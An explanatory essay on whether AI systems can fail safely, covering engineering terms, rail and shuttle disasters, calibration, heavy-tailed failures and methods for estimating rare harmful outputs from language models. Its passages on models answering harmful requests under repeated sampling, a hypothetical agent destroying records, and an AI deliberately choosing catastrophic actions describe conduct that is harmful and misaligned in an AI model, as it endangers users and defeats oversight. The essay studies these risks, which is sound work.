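# Can AI systems be made to fail safely?

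## What it means to fail safely

Fail-safe design means assuming that a machine will break and building it to end up in a harmless state when it does. A train that loses its brake pressure stops, and a nuclear reactor with a serious fault shuts down. The idea is much older than computers. It matters for artificial intelligence because most AI systems now use models that learn from data, and even the best of these models are sometimes wrong. The safety of these systems therefore depends partly on what happens after a wrong answer. Engineers have separate words for the steps between a wrong answer and an injured person, although several of those words mean much the same thing in everyday speech.

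### From error to harm

A hospital might use a learned model to estimate, from each chest scan, the probability that the patient has a tumour. Software then sends the scans with a high probability to a radiologist and files the rest. If the model gives a probability of 3% to a scan that does show a tumour, it has made an *error*, whatever happens next. A radiologist who looks through the filed scans might still spot the tumour, and the patient would be treated. If nobody spots it, the patient goes home untreated. This is a *failure*, meaning that the whole system of model, software and staff has not done what it should.

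*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which tried to settle common terms for several branches of engineering, stresses that many errors never become failures. It uses "error" more broadly, for any incorrect part of a system's state that could lead to a failure, including a model's wrong output. Sometimes redundancy, deliberate or not, catches the error, as the radiologist did. Sometimes the wrong output has no effect because a repeat scan replaces it before anyone acts on it. Failures can also happen without any error by the model. For example, it may flag a tumour correctly while the software sends the alert to a doctor who no longer works there.

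A *hazard* is a condition in which an accident can happen. In this hospital, the hazard is that nobody has to look again at a scan the model rates as low-risk. On most days this does no damage, because most of those patients are healthy. *Harm* is the damage, here an illness that goes untreated. *Severity* is the size of the damage, which may range from nothing after a week's delay to death after a year's delay.

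Avižienis and colleagues grade failures by severity and define the two ends of the scale by comparing the harm a failure does with the benefit the system provides when it works. The harm is about as large as the benefit in a minor failure, and orders of magnitude larger, or too large to compare, in a catastrophic one. The number of levels in between depends on the application.

Risk combines severity with frequency, so rare nuclear meltdowns and common car crashes can both be serious risks. Every system carries some risk, and engineers call a system safe when its risk falls below what society will tolerate. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) calls it a common misconception that a system is either safe or unsafe. The tolerable level of risk also varies. An air force, for example, may accept more risk from an aircraft than an airline would from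 the same one.

### Ways to fail

The standard example of a *fail-safe* device is the train brake, in which compressed air holds the brakes off. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054* describes a pipe that runs the length of the train at about 90 pounds per square inch, with a valve and an air reservoir on each car. When the pressure in the pipe drops, the valve lets air from the reservoir into the car's brake cylinder, which presses the brake shoes against the wheels. The driver brakes by letting air out of the pipe. If the train breaks in two, the air escapes and both halves brake. A stopped train is in a *safe state*, a condition a system can enter and stay in without causing serious harm. In a simpler design, air from the locomotive pushes the brakes on directly, so a burst hose leaves the train with no brakes.

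The same investigation shows that this protection can be narrow. In July 2013 an engineer parked an oil train of 72 tank cars on a slope about seven miles above the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic. Seven hand brakes and the locomotives' air brakes held it in place. The locomotives' brakes were direct brakes, which release when air leaks out. After a fire on the lead locomotive, firefighters shut it down, which stopped its compressor. Air then leaked from the system at about one pound per square inch per minute. The valves on the cars should have applied the automatic brakes as the pressure fell, but according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary*, the leak was too slow and steady to trigger them. The locomotive brakes weakened, the train rolled into the town at 65 miles per hour, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.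 A brake that is fail-safe against a broken pipe may not be fail-safe against a slow leak, so a claim that a system is fail-safe needs to list the failures it covers.

A *fail-silent* system delivers either the right service or none. A pressure gauge that goes blank when it develops a fault is fail-silent, but one that sticks at a plausible number is not. Silence protects people only if somebody notices it. A smoke alarm with a flat battery is also silent, and a sleeping family can't tell it from a working alarm in a house with no fire. A model can be usefully silent through *abstention*, which means giving no answer and passing the case to someone else. If a model abstains on a hospital scan, for example, the hospital needs a rule that sends the scan to a radiologist instead of letting it be filed without a result.

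Some systems have no safe state they can easily reach. Leveson (2003) points out in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* that a nuclear plant can rely on shutdown as its main safety measure, but an aircraft in flight can't always shut its systems down. The aircraft has to be *fail-operational*, meaning it keeps working after a failure because stopping would be dangerous. Designers achieve this largely through redundancy, such as several separately controlled engines. This can work extremely well. The National Academies cite a fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights for commercial jets in 2022. At that rate, a person who flew every day would go about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident.

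Redundancy, however, depends on barriers failing independently. If two barriers each fail once in a thousand demands, and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million. Leveson notes that nuclear engineers have justified multiplying failure rates this way by building barriers on different physical principles, and that replacing physical devices with software undermines the assumption of independence. Likewise, in the hospital, a second copy of the same model reading the same scan would repeat the first copy's mistake.

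*Graceful degradation* means losing performance step by step as conditions worsen. Many cars have two separate hydraulic brake circuits, so a leak in one halves the braking force, but the driver can still stop over a longer distance. *Brittleness* is the opposite, where performance holds up to some limit and then collapses. A concrete beam with too much steel can break suddenly under an excessive load, while one with less steel cracks and sags first, giving people time to get out.

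Learned models can be brittle in a similar way. *Safety*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon University textbook on machine learning, describes a model that recognises a stop sign but misreads it when the picture is slightly rotated or the weather is foggy. In one deliberate attack, a few small stickers on the stop sign made the model classify it as a speed limit sign. This happens partly because a model that sorts pictures into classes divides the space of all possible pictures into regions, one for each answer, and close to a border a tiny change in the picture can produce a different answer. Training can move the borders, but any model with more than one possible answer has them.

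### Reliability and safety

*Reliability* is the property of performing as specified, and engineers often measure it by the average time between failures. Leveson argues that it coincides with safety only in special cases, so a system can be unsafe even if its parts don't break. In one of her examples, engineers make a pressure tank more reliable by raising its burst pressure relative to its normal working pressure, but this often adds new dangers of explosion or chemical reaction if the tank does rupture.

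*Safety* retells the example with a tank of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but if it does, the burst may happen at a much higher pressure and do more damage. A relief valve that lets gas out when the pressure climbs too high prevents the dangerous build-up, even in a tank with thinner and less reliable walls. The system still departs from normal service when the valve opens, but only mildly.

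In *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research*, Dean, Gilbert and colleagues (2021) distinguish how likely a system is to fail (robustness) from whether it can fail safely (resiliency). In their view, AI safety research at the time concentrated on robustness by trying to build systems whose goals match human values from the start. Engineers of robots and other physical systems, who inherited habits from aerospace, worked on both.

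Accidents can also happen when every part works. Leveson describes one at a chemical reactor in England, where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water. The programmers had been told that if any fault occurred in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were. When the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, it sounded the alarm and froze the controls, as specified. It happened to have just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the flow of water stayed low. The reactor overheated, the relief valve opened, and the contents went into the atmosphere.

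No component failed, so more reliable parts would not have helped. Holding everything still was probably a sensible fail-safe rule at most moments, but it is not safe for a reactor that has just received catalyst. The relief valve vented the chemicals into the open air, so it did not make the outcome harmless. Leveson's remedy is to open the water valve before the catalyst valve.

For this reason, safety engineers treat safety as a property of a whole system, including its people and surroundings. *Safety* even states that a learned model cannot be unsafe by itself. A model turns one set of numbers into another, and harm becomes possible when its output moves a machine or a person acts on it. In a hospital where a radiologist reads every scan and the scan-reading model offers a second opinion, a tumour the model misses goes undetected only if the radiologist misses it too. The hospital that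 files low-probability scans unread sends sick people home, using the same model with the same error rate.

The chapter recommends treating every learned model as an unreliable component and building the rest of the system accordingly. One option is a *guard*, a separate component that checks the model's action and can block it or switch to a fallback. Another is to make actions reversible, so that someone can undo a mistake before it does damage.

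### Why learned models make errors

A *probabilistic model* here means a learned model that assigns probabilities to possible outputs. The scan reader might compute a raw score of 2 for "tumour" and 0 for "clear". A standard formula, the softmax, turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. For "tumour" this gives *e*² / (*e*² + *e*⁰), or about 88%. The scores come from a network with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, which training tunes to reduce the model's mistakes on a collection of examples.

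The National Academies explain why trained models still make some mistakes. Training rarely finds settings that remove every mistake even on the training examples, and success on those examples does not guarantee success on new cases. Mathematical guarantees can limit mistakes on new cases, but only under assumptions that real use violates. The input may also lack the information a model needs. If a tumour is too small to show on a scan, no amount of training will let a model find it from that scan. Some safety standards allow for critical subsystems that fail less than once in a billion, and the National Academies judged it essentially impossible to reach that rate through statistical learning alone.

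Errors are easier to manage if a model's stated probabilities are reliable. A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right in 90% of the cases where it is 90% confident. Researchers check this by grouping a model's answers by confidence and comparing the confidence in each group with the share of correct answers. A calibrated model is not necessarily useful. If 2% of patients have a tumour, a model that answers "2%" for every scan is perfectly calibrated but does not help doctors tell which patients have one.

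Calibration is useful to a system designer, though. If a calibrated model gives each of 10,000 scans a 3% probability of showing a tumour, and the hospital files them all, about 300 of those patients have a tumour that nobody will look for. From this estimate, the hospital can tell that its threshold is too high and lower it before anyone is harmed.

That calculation becomes unreliable under *distribution shift*, a difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it meets in use. For example, the hospital might buy a new scanner or begin to treat children, so that its scans no longer resemble the training examples. The error rate then usually rises, which is dangerous because the model's confidence often doesn't fall with it. *Graceful Degradation and Related Fields* (Dymond, 2021), a survey of work on image-reading models, identifies overconfidence in wrong answers as the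 most prominent problem with unfamiliar data. If the model still reported a 3% chance of a tumour in the hospital's 10,000 filed scans when the true share had risen to 10%, 1,000 patients would go home with a tumour instead of 300, and nothing in the model's output would reveal the change.

Detecting the shift from outside is also hard. The National Academies note that existing methods struggle to tell whether the training data covers a new input. One reason is that images have so many pixels that every image is far from every other when compared pixel by pixel.

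Dymond defines graceful degradation for learned models as keeping the loss of performance as small as possible while the data moves away from what the model was trained on. A model might report low confidence and leave the case to a person, or it might give a coarser answer. For example, a drone surveying a disaster could report that an area is flooded without saying what kind of land is under the water. Both responses depend on the model's uncertainty rising when the data becomes unfamiliar, which overconfidence prevents.

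According to one argument, a probabilistic model will always be wrong some of the time, so it can fail in only two ways, safely or catastrophically. The argument for this *two-outcome claim* includes a comparison between the model and a person who keeps taking risks until one ends in harm.

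## The argument that there are only two ways to fail

No well-known text sets out the two-outcome claim together with all the steps that lead to it. Several published works defend parts of it, however, and they suggest the following reconstruction:

1. A probabilistic model has some chance of error every time someone uses it, and no amount of training brings that chance to zero.
2. Some of its errors will lead to failures.
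3. Every failure is either safe or catastrophic.
4. Nobody can tell beforehand which of the two the next failure will be.
5. So anyone who keeps using the model will eventually cause a catastrophe, like a person who keeps taking risks until one ends in harm.

*The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) defends the first premise for reasons much like those the National Academies give. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adds that people now use language models so much that behaviour too rare for developers to see in testing is likely to appear in use.

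The argument most similar to this one as a whole is in *AI Safety*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but would not stop her from falling. Giving it to her would be wrong, because a fall from higher up could kill her. Likewise, they argue, if a serious AI failure is certain, and failures get worse as AI gets more powerful, then safety measures that only postpone the first failure make it worse. Their conclusion differs from the two-outcome claim, but it also depends on failure being certain. *AI Safety* defines an AI failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. Such an event isn't certain just because a model will sometimes be wrong.

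The claim that there are only two ways to fail can mean several things, and each needs different evidence. It might mean only that failures can be divided into catastrophic ones and all others, or it might mean that failures actually cluster at two extremes. It could also mean that nobody can predict which kind will come next, or that catastrophe is certain if people keep using the system.

### A line on a scale

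Safety researchers often divide outcomes by severity. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) counts an unwanted outcome as a harm only if its severity exceeds some threshold. Anyone can divide a scale this way, so the threshold doesn't show that there are only two kinds of outcome. A tailor could sort customers into those above and below 180 centimetres, even though people's heights vary continuously.

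The number of failures counted as catastrophes depends on where evaluators draw the line. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) studied how often language models comply with dangerous requests. An automatic judge gave each answer a harm score of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and the researchers counted scores of 0.75 and above as harmful. Had they set the threshold at 0.5, they might have counted more harmful answers from the same models. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) instead treats severity as a number and estimates the probability that it reaches whatever threshold the evaluator picks.

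If the two-outcome claim only means that every failure falls on one side of a line, it is also true of bicycles and bridges, and nothing about AI follows from it. It also makes it easy to mistake every failure short of catastrophe for a safe one. A hospital that calls a failure catastrophic only when a patient dies would have to call it safe when a patient loses a lung because of a late diagnosis. Lingua Franca's *Errata*, part of a guide for designers of AI products, describes errors that range from catastrophic to unexpectedly beneficial. One example is software that transcribes a document with about 90% of the words right. The transcript is still useful, but somebody needs to correct it.

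### Clusters and heavy tails

Some systems do have two very different outcomes with little in between. On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Cold weather that morning had stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints between sections of its booster rockets, and the rings in one joint failed to hold back the hot gas. A threshold system like this, where the crew's survival depended on whether the seals held, is an extreme case of brittleness.

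Engineers had some warning even about the O-rings, though. They had found that hot gas had damaged the rings on several earlier flights, all of which landed safely. The damage could vary in severity, even though the crew would either survive or die.

In other systems, the harm grows with the size of the error. If a model overestimates a bakery's sales by 10 loaves, the bakery throws away 10, and if it overestimates them by 20, the bakery throws away 20. The same model can be used in both kinds of system. A farmer who uses a forecast of river levels to plan irrigation loses a little more with each centimetre of error, while a town that relies on the same forecast may lose nothing until the water rises above its dyke.

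Between these cases are systems whose failures come in every size, where small failures are common and enormous ones are rare, but not rare enough to ignore. Statisticians call this kind of distribution *heavy-tailed*. Suppose every failure of some system costs at least $1,000, and each tenfold rise in cost makes a failure ten times rarer. Out of 1,000 failures, we would expect:

- about 900 that cost less than $10,000
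- about 90 that cost between $10,000 and $100,000
- about nine that cost between $100,000 and $1 million
- about one that costs more than $1 million.

Each of the first three groups would cost about $2.3 million in total, although the third contains only nine failures. If costs instead followed an exponential distribution, which has a lighter tail, with an average of $10,000, only about one failure in 22,000 would cost more than $100,000. Failures above $1 million would practically never happen.

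A heavy tail can look like two clusters to someone who only hears about the extremes. Newspapers report the million-dollar failure, users shrug off the 900 small ones, and perhaps nobody collects the 99 in between, which can serve as warnings. If failures did cluster at the extremes, a long record of harmless ones would give no hint of how bad the next could be. Premises about probability aren't enough to determine which pattern a system follows, so someone has to measure it.

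Ordinary training does little to prevent rare disasters, because it lowers the average error and rare events hardly affect that average. Suppose a model errs on 2% of inputs, and one error per million inputs is catastrophic. Lowering the error rate from 2% to 1.99% removes 100 errors per million inputs, and the catastrophic one may not be among them. If training counts all errors equally, this small improvement counts 100 times as much as removing the catastrophic error.

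*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) attributes very bad outputs on a few rare inputs to this averaging. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* makes the same point about machine learning in general. Developers could give harmful errors more weight, but as Varshney and Alemzadeh note, the usual training objectives measure how far a prediction is from the truth rather than how much a mistake harms people. Weighting also helps only if the training examples include the cases where errors do harm, and a one-in-a-million case may be missing.

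### Predicting rare failures

The fourth premise, that nobody can tell which kind of failure comes next, is often true of individual failures. *Normal accident theory*, set out by the sociologist Charles Perrow in 1984, holds that accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and depend tightly on one another. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) apply the theory to AI in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*. Operators can't understand the chain of events in such accidents, and giving AI a larger and more complex role makes this more likely.

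People's sense of what is difficult can also mislead them about where a model will fail. Stadelmann and colleagues describe a model that got a riddle wrong even though the riddle stated the answer. In the riddle, a surgeon who is a boy's father says he can't operate on his son, and the model had to say how the surgeon is related to the boy. It answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother, probably because it had seen many versions of a similar riddle in which that is correct.

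But rates can be predictable when single events are not. An insurer can't say which houses will burn down this year, but it can say roughly how many will. AI developers can similarly estimate how often common misbehaviour will occur. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), researchers took recent conversations, removed the old model's last reply and had a new model write one instead. They compared how often 20 kinds of bad behaviour appeared in these replies with how often the same behaviours appeared after release. The typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.5. However, the method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and a catastrophe may be much rarer than that.

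For rarer outputs, researchers need a better method than counting. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) posed the general problem of estimating how likely an output is when it is too rare to find by random sampling, and compared several methods on small models. One was *importance sampling*, which means making the rare event more common and then correcting for the change. Angell and colleagues use it by altering a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often. If the altered model gives a particular harmful answer 100 times as often as the original, each appearance of that answer counts as one hundredth of an appearance. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

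Another method breaks a rare event into more common steps. For example, a one-in-a-million event can be split into six steps that each have a one-in-ten chance. Researchers test many inputs, keep the 10% that come closest to triggering the behaviour, generate new inputs that are at least as close, and repeat. Parulekar and Liu used a version of this method to estimate probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, but only for single words or word fragments in small models. Eshra and colleagues applied the idea to ten open models and two leading commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 tests. They looked for answers that were far too long and, in the open models, endless repetition. Their estimates are based on artificial prompts, so they can be used to compare models but not to predict how often real users would see the behaviour.

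Developers can also extrapolate from near misses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each test question was to produce a harmful answer, even if the model usually refused. On a suitable scale, the riskiest questions lie close to a straight line, and extending the line gives a forecast for many more questions. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten.

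Extrapolating along a straight line can go badly wrong if the tail bends or if real use includes a kind of question missing from the test. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used the method on real prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. They point out that if a model's behaviour on common inputs reveals little about its behaviour on rare ones, no forecaster who sees only the common inputs can do better.

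Their remedy is to change the model. In a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, they trained it so that a forecast from a small set of tests matched its worst behaviour on a larger set. This cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. The same approach cut it by a factor of 14 in a simple simulated world with rare traps. In both experiments, training also lowered the worst-case risk, so the models didn't become predictable by becoming more dangerous.

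The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, hopes to avoid the need for examples of bad behaviour by studying a network's internal structure. Its *Competing with sampling* describes a catastrophe that happens only if three independent conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance of all three is one in 10¹⁸, which makes the catastrophe far too rare to find by random testing, but anyone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each one's probability separately with about three million samples in total. In principle, developers could then train against a disaster that nobody has observed, as *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) proposes. That paper's method has good guarantees only for simple, untrained networks, so it is far from being usable on a working language model.

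The fourth premise is therefore too strong for the kinds of behaviour that tests cover, though it may still be right about other kinds. Most of these methods also estimate how often certain outputs appear, not how much harm those outputs do.

### Is catastrophe certain in the end?

Suppose a company lets an AI agent manage its records, and on each task the agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of permanently destroying them. If we call this chance *p* and the tasks are independent, the records survive *n* tasks with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that the agent destroys them at some point is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 63% after 10,000 tasks.

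If the company adds a guard that independently catches 99% of the destructive actions, *p* falls to one in a million, and the chance of catastrophe over 10,000 tasks falls to about 1%. Over 100,000 tasks, the chance is 9.5%.

| Number of tasks | Chance of catastrophe without the guard | Chance with the guard |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | 9.5% |
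| 1,000,000 | practically 100% | 63% |

The guard lets the company do 100 times as many tasks at the same risk, but as long as *p* stays constant and above zero, the chance of catastrophe still approaches 100% as it does more tasks.

Small risks can add up quickly in ordinary use too. Stadelmann and colleagues describe a model that inspects manufactured items using up to 30 pictures of each. If it misjudges 5% of the pictures and the errors are independent, it makes at least one mistake on 78.5% of items with 30 pictures. Angell and colleagues imagine a model that answers a million requests a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm. It would give one harmful answer per day on average, and none on about 37% of days.

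When some tasks are riskier than others, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ), with a separate risk for each task. Jones and colleagues use this version and find that much of the total risk often comes from the few riskiest requests. A developer may reduce the total risk more by identifying and blocking those requests than by making the model slightly safer everywhere.

Both formulas assume that the tasks are independent. Suppose instead that 99 out of 100 agents never destroy records, while one in 100 has a hidden flaw and destroys them on 1% of its tasks. A company that picks an agent at random still faces a 1 in 10,000 risk on its first task. But its chance of a catastrophe within 10,000 tasks is only about 1%, and it will never rise above that, because a sound agent never destroys records. However, if every company uses the same agent, either none of them will lose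 its records or nearly all of them will.

Risk can also fall over time as developers learn from near misses. If the chance of catastrophe is 1% in the first year and halves every year after that, the yearly risks add up to no more than 2%, even over an unlimited future. The chance of at least one catastrophe can't be larger than this sum. For independent risks that are each below 100%, catastrophe is certain in the long run only if their sum grows without limit.

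That can happen even if the yearly risk falls towards zero. If it is 1% in the first year, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on, the sum of the yearly risks grows without limit, but very slowly. The chance of catastrophe is about 7% after 1,000 years and would take about 10⁴³ years to reach 63%. Williams and Yampolskiy quote other safety researchers as saying that "inevitability is immaterial for practical purposes" if the accident is likely to take far longer to happen than the system will be in operation.

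Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can keep improving fast enough. Safety measures depend on people who write rules and code and on physical devices such as power switches, and these can only become so reliable. Each further step towards perfect safety also tends to be harder than the last, while a powerful system can do damage without precision. If they are right, the yearly risk might stop falling at some minimum, and the sum of the yearly risks would again grow without limit. But how soon a catastrophe becomes likely depends on that minimum. At 0.01% a year, the chance of catastrophe would reach 63% after about 10,000 years, while at 5% a year it would do so after about 20.

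Risk may even rise after a long safe period. Williams and Yampolskiy describe how a good safety record can make an organisation complacent, so its staff gradually stop following written procedures. An accident then happens when an unusual event requires everyone to work closely together again.

So catastrophe is certain only if people keep using the system, the risk does not shrink fast enough, and the system can cause a catastrophe. The last condition is easy to overlook. *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, by Snover, a retired Microsoft and Google engineer, gives the example of an app that can only answer "hot dog" or "not hot dog" and could be wrong a billion times without seriously hurting anyone.

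The Alignment Research Center argues that catastrophic actions are too complex for an AI system to stumble into at random, even if it has the power to carry them out. It sees a greater danger in a system that sometimes chooses such actions deliberately. The risk would then depend on the system's goals and opportunities, and its general error rate would be a poor measure of that risk. If a single failure of a very powerful system were final, there would also be no chance to learn from it.

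### Does it matter that the model is probabilistic?

Programs without randomness also fail. The computer at the chemical reactor in England followed its instructions exactly, and the reactor still overheated. Williams and Yampolskiy describe a failure in automatic controllers of the 1970s and 1980s that adjusted themselves to the machinery they controlled. While the machinery ran smoothly, its signals varied too little for the controller to estimate its settings correctly, so the settings drifted. After a long quiet period, the system could suddenly begin to oscillate. The oscillation varied the signals enough for the controller to correct its settings, and the system became stable again. Designers could not predict this because it happened only when the controller ran real machinery.

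Chance does affect language models, however. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment, and the software can either choose at random by these probabilities or always take the most probable one. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. When the software always took the most probable word, the model gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When the software chose at random and the researchers sent each request 10,000 times, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that a model will always refuse, and someone who wants a harmful answer can keep asking.

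Removing the randomness would not remove the risk. The 1.6% of requests that produced harmful answers would produce them every time, and other wordings might produce them too. Eshra and colleagues always take the most probable word, so the probabilities they report come entirely from the variety of prompts. A deterministic model given a million different inputs can still fail on a few of them, and to an observer this may look much like chance.

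A component that fails at random can also be part of a safe system. Snover compares a model to a hard disk, which will eventually break. A hospital that keeps its only copy of patient records on one disk has an unsafe system, but the disk is much less of a problem if disks in distant cities hold copies. Like *Safety*, Snover concludes that a model can't be safe or unsafe by itself, and compares calling it either one to calling the number seven heavier than four. Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reaches a similar view from Leveson's work.

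On this view, only a whole system can fail safely or catastrophically, so the two-outcome claim is about the wrong thing. This reply is convincing for a hot-dog app or a hospital scan reader, where engineers can list the possible harms and build checks against them.

It is less helpful when the model makes up most of the system. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) recommends outside checks for systems ranging from self-driving cars, where AI may handle only perception, to general language models that operate a computer for someone. But correct actions are hard to specify for a general assistant, and the checker will often need to be an AI model itself. Like a second copy of the scan reader, it may share the first model's mistakes, so a checker that catches 99% of errors in tests could miss far more than 1% of the errors that matter.

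## The comparison with people who take risks

According to the comparison, a probabilistic model is like a person who keeps taking risks. It is sometimes wrong, and its mistakes usually do no damage, but eventually one of them does a great deal. Someone who drives home far above the speed limit every night may go years without an accident, and a climber who never uses a rope may finish hundreds of climbs unhurt. Each success makes the next attempt feel safer, until the driver meets a stopped lorry around a bend or the climber's foot slips.

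The more often someone takes a risk, the more likely it is to go wrong at least once. The comparison also suggests that past success is weak evidence of safety, and that confidence grows faster than safety does.

### What a safe record can prove

Science Serving Society's *How You Can Reduce Your Risk* (1991), a book chapter by a traffic crash researcher, describes an average driver with a 10% chance of crashing each year. This driver will more likely than not go six and a half years without a crash, but over 60 years should expect about six crashes and has a more than 99.7% chance of at least one. Drivers get no hint of this from everyday experience, and when the crash comes, many see it as a freak event, although their usual way of driving made it almost inevitable.

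Tailgating is an example. Driving manuals usually advise staying at least two seconds behind the car in front, but one study found that drivers following another car stayed only 1.32 seconds behind on average. They are comfortable with this because the car in front has hardly ever stopped suddenly. They also gain almost nothing, since someone who stays two seconds behind instead of half a second arrives only 1.5 seconds later.

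A safe record can be weak evidence that someone is careful. Suppose a driver is equally likely to be careful, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of crashing on each trip, or reckless, with a 1 in 10,000 chance. After 1,000 trips without a crash, the probability that the driver is careful rises only from 50% to 52%, because even a reckless driver gets through 1,000 trips about 90% of the time. As a rule of thumb, *n* safe trips in a row show with 95% confidence only that the risk per trip is below about 3/*n*, so it takes about 30,000 safe trips to show that the risk is below 1 in 10,000.

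If an AI agent has completed 1,000 tasks without destroying any records, that is good evidence against a 1% risk per task but almost no evidence against a risk of 1 in 10,000. The evidence also applies only to similar tasks, so it is a poor guide to the agent's behaviour after a distribution shift, just as a driver's record in summer is a poor guide to how safely they drive on ice.

### Near misses and shifting standards

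Near misses ought to help, because they happen more often than disasters and reveal weaknesses before anyone gets hurt. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested whether people use them this way, defining a near miss as an event in which chance helped prevent a failure. In their first study, students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and lower after a failure.

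A second set of studies looked at what people did next. In one experiment, reported in a companion to Dillon and Tinsley's paper, everyone received the same data on failures, but only one group read an extra paragraph about near misses. That group tended to choose the riskier option. Dillon and Tinsley found that people felt safer after learning of near misses without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. The riskier choice could have been reasonable if the near misses had led them to lower that estimate.

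How people respond to a near miss also depends on how they interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people underestimate later dangers and take more risks when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. A homeowner whose house survives a hurricane may conclude that the house is strong, but may decide to leave next time if a tree narrowly missed the roof.

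AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses* calls the research "unequivocal" that people more often find near misses reassuring than alarming. Evidence from outside the laboratory is more mixed. In *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?*, a survey of agricultural students in Ireland, 106 students had had a close call on a farm in the past year. Between 78% and 91% of them, depending on the type of risk, reported a high sense of danger. Close calls were associated with a greater sense of danger overall, but the survey did not measure whether students worked more carefully. PreventionWeb describes a study of people in South Carolina who had evacuated in 1996 for Hurricane Bertha, which then missed them. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the unnecessary evacuation played only a minor role in their decisions about whether to leave.

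Organisations can also get used to warning signs. The space shuttle's O-rings were not supposed to suffer any damage, but engineers analysed damaged rings from earlier flights and concluded that the seals still had a margin of safety. They then came to treat some damage as normal and judged later damage against that standard. According to Motherboard's *How Mistakes Were Made*, managers at NASA and Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, classed the problem as "an acceptable flight risk" instead of redesigning the part.

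The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the *normalization of deviance* in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). In her account, each decision looked reasonable next to the one before it, and people inside the organisation stopped seeing the damage as a departure from the design. She did not think managers had knowingly broken the rules to keep to a schedule. This makes the problem harder to fix, because stricter obedience to the rules would not have stopped the standard itself from shifting.

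A hospital could drift in the same way. Suppose it files scans unread if its model gives them less than a 1% chance of showing a tumour. After a year with no known missed tumours, it raises the limit to 2%, and after another such year, to 3%. Tumours can take years to cause symptoms, so those years may be very weak evidence that the higher limits are safe.

The hospital's staff grow bolder here, but the model does not. It gives the same scan the same probability as before, because it does not learn from errors that happened to cause no harm unless somebody retrains it. In the comparison, the person who takes the risks also becomes overconfident, whereas with AI the model makes the errors and the people who decide how much to rely on it are usually the ones who become overconfident. The research on near misses is therefore good evidence about those people but little evidence about the model.

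### Do people use up their safety?

Engineers often estimate the benefit of a safety device by assuming that people will behave as they did before. For example, they might calculate that a new guardrail cuts a driver's chance of dying on impact by 10%. Science Serving Society separates this estimate from the actual change in safety, which also depends on how road users respond. *Risk compensation* means taking more risks in response to protection.

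Taking more risk when better protected can be rational. Suppose driving fast saves someone $2 worth of time per trip but raises the chance of an injury from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. If an injury costs the driver $200,000, speeding adds $4 to the expected cost of a trip, so it isn't worthwhile. An airbag that reduces the cost of an injury to $80,000 also reduces the added cost of speeding to $1.60. Speeding is now worthwhile, so the driver speeds, and the expected cost of injuries rises from $2 per trip before the airbag to $2.40. The faster driving also puts pedestrians at greater risk, and the airbag doesn't protect them.

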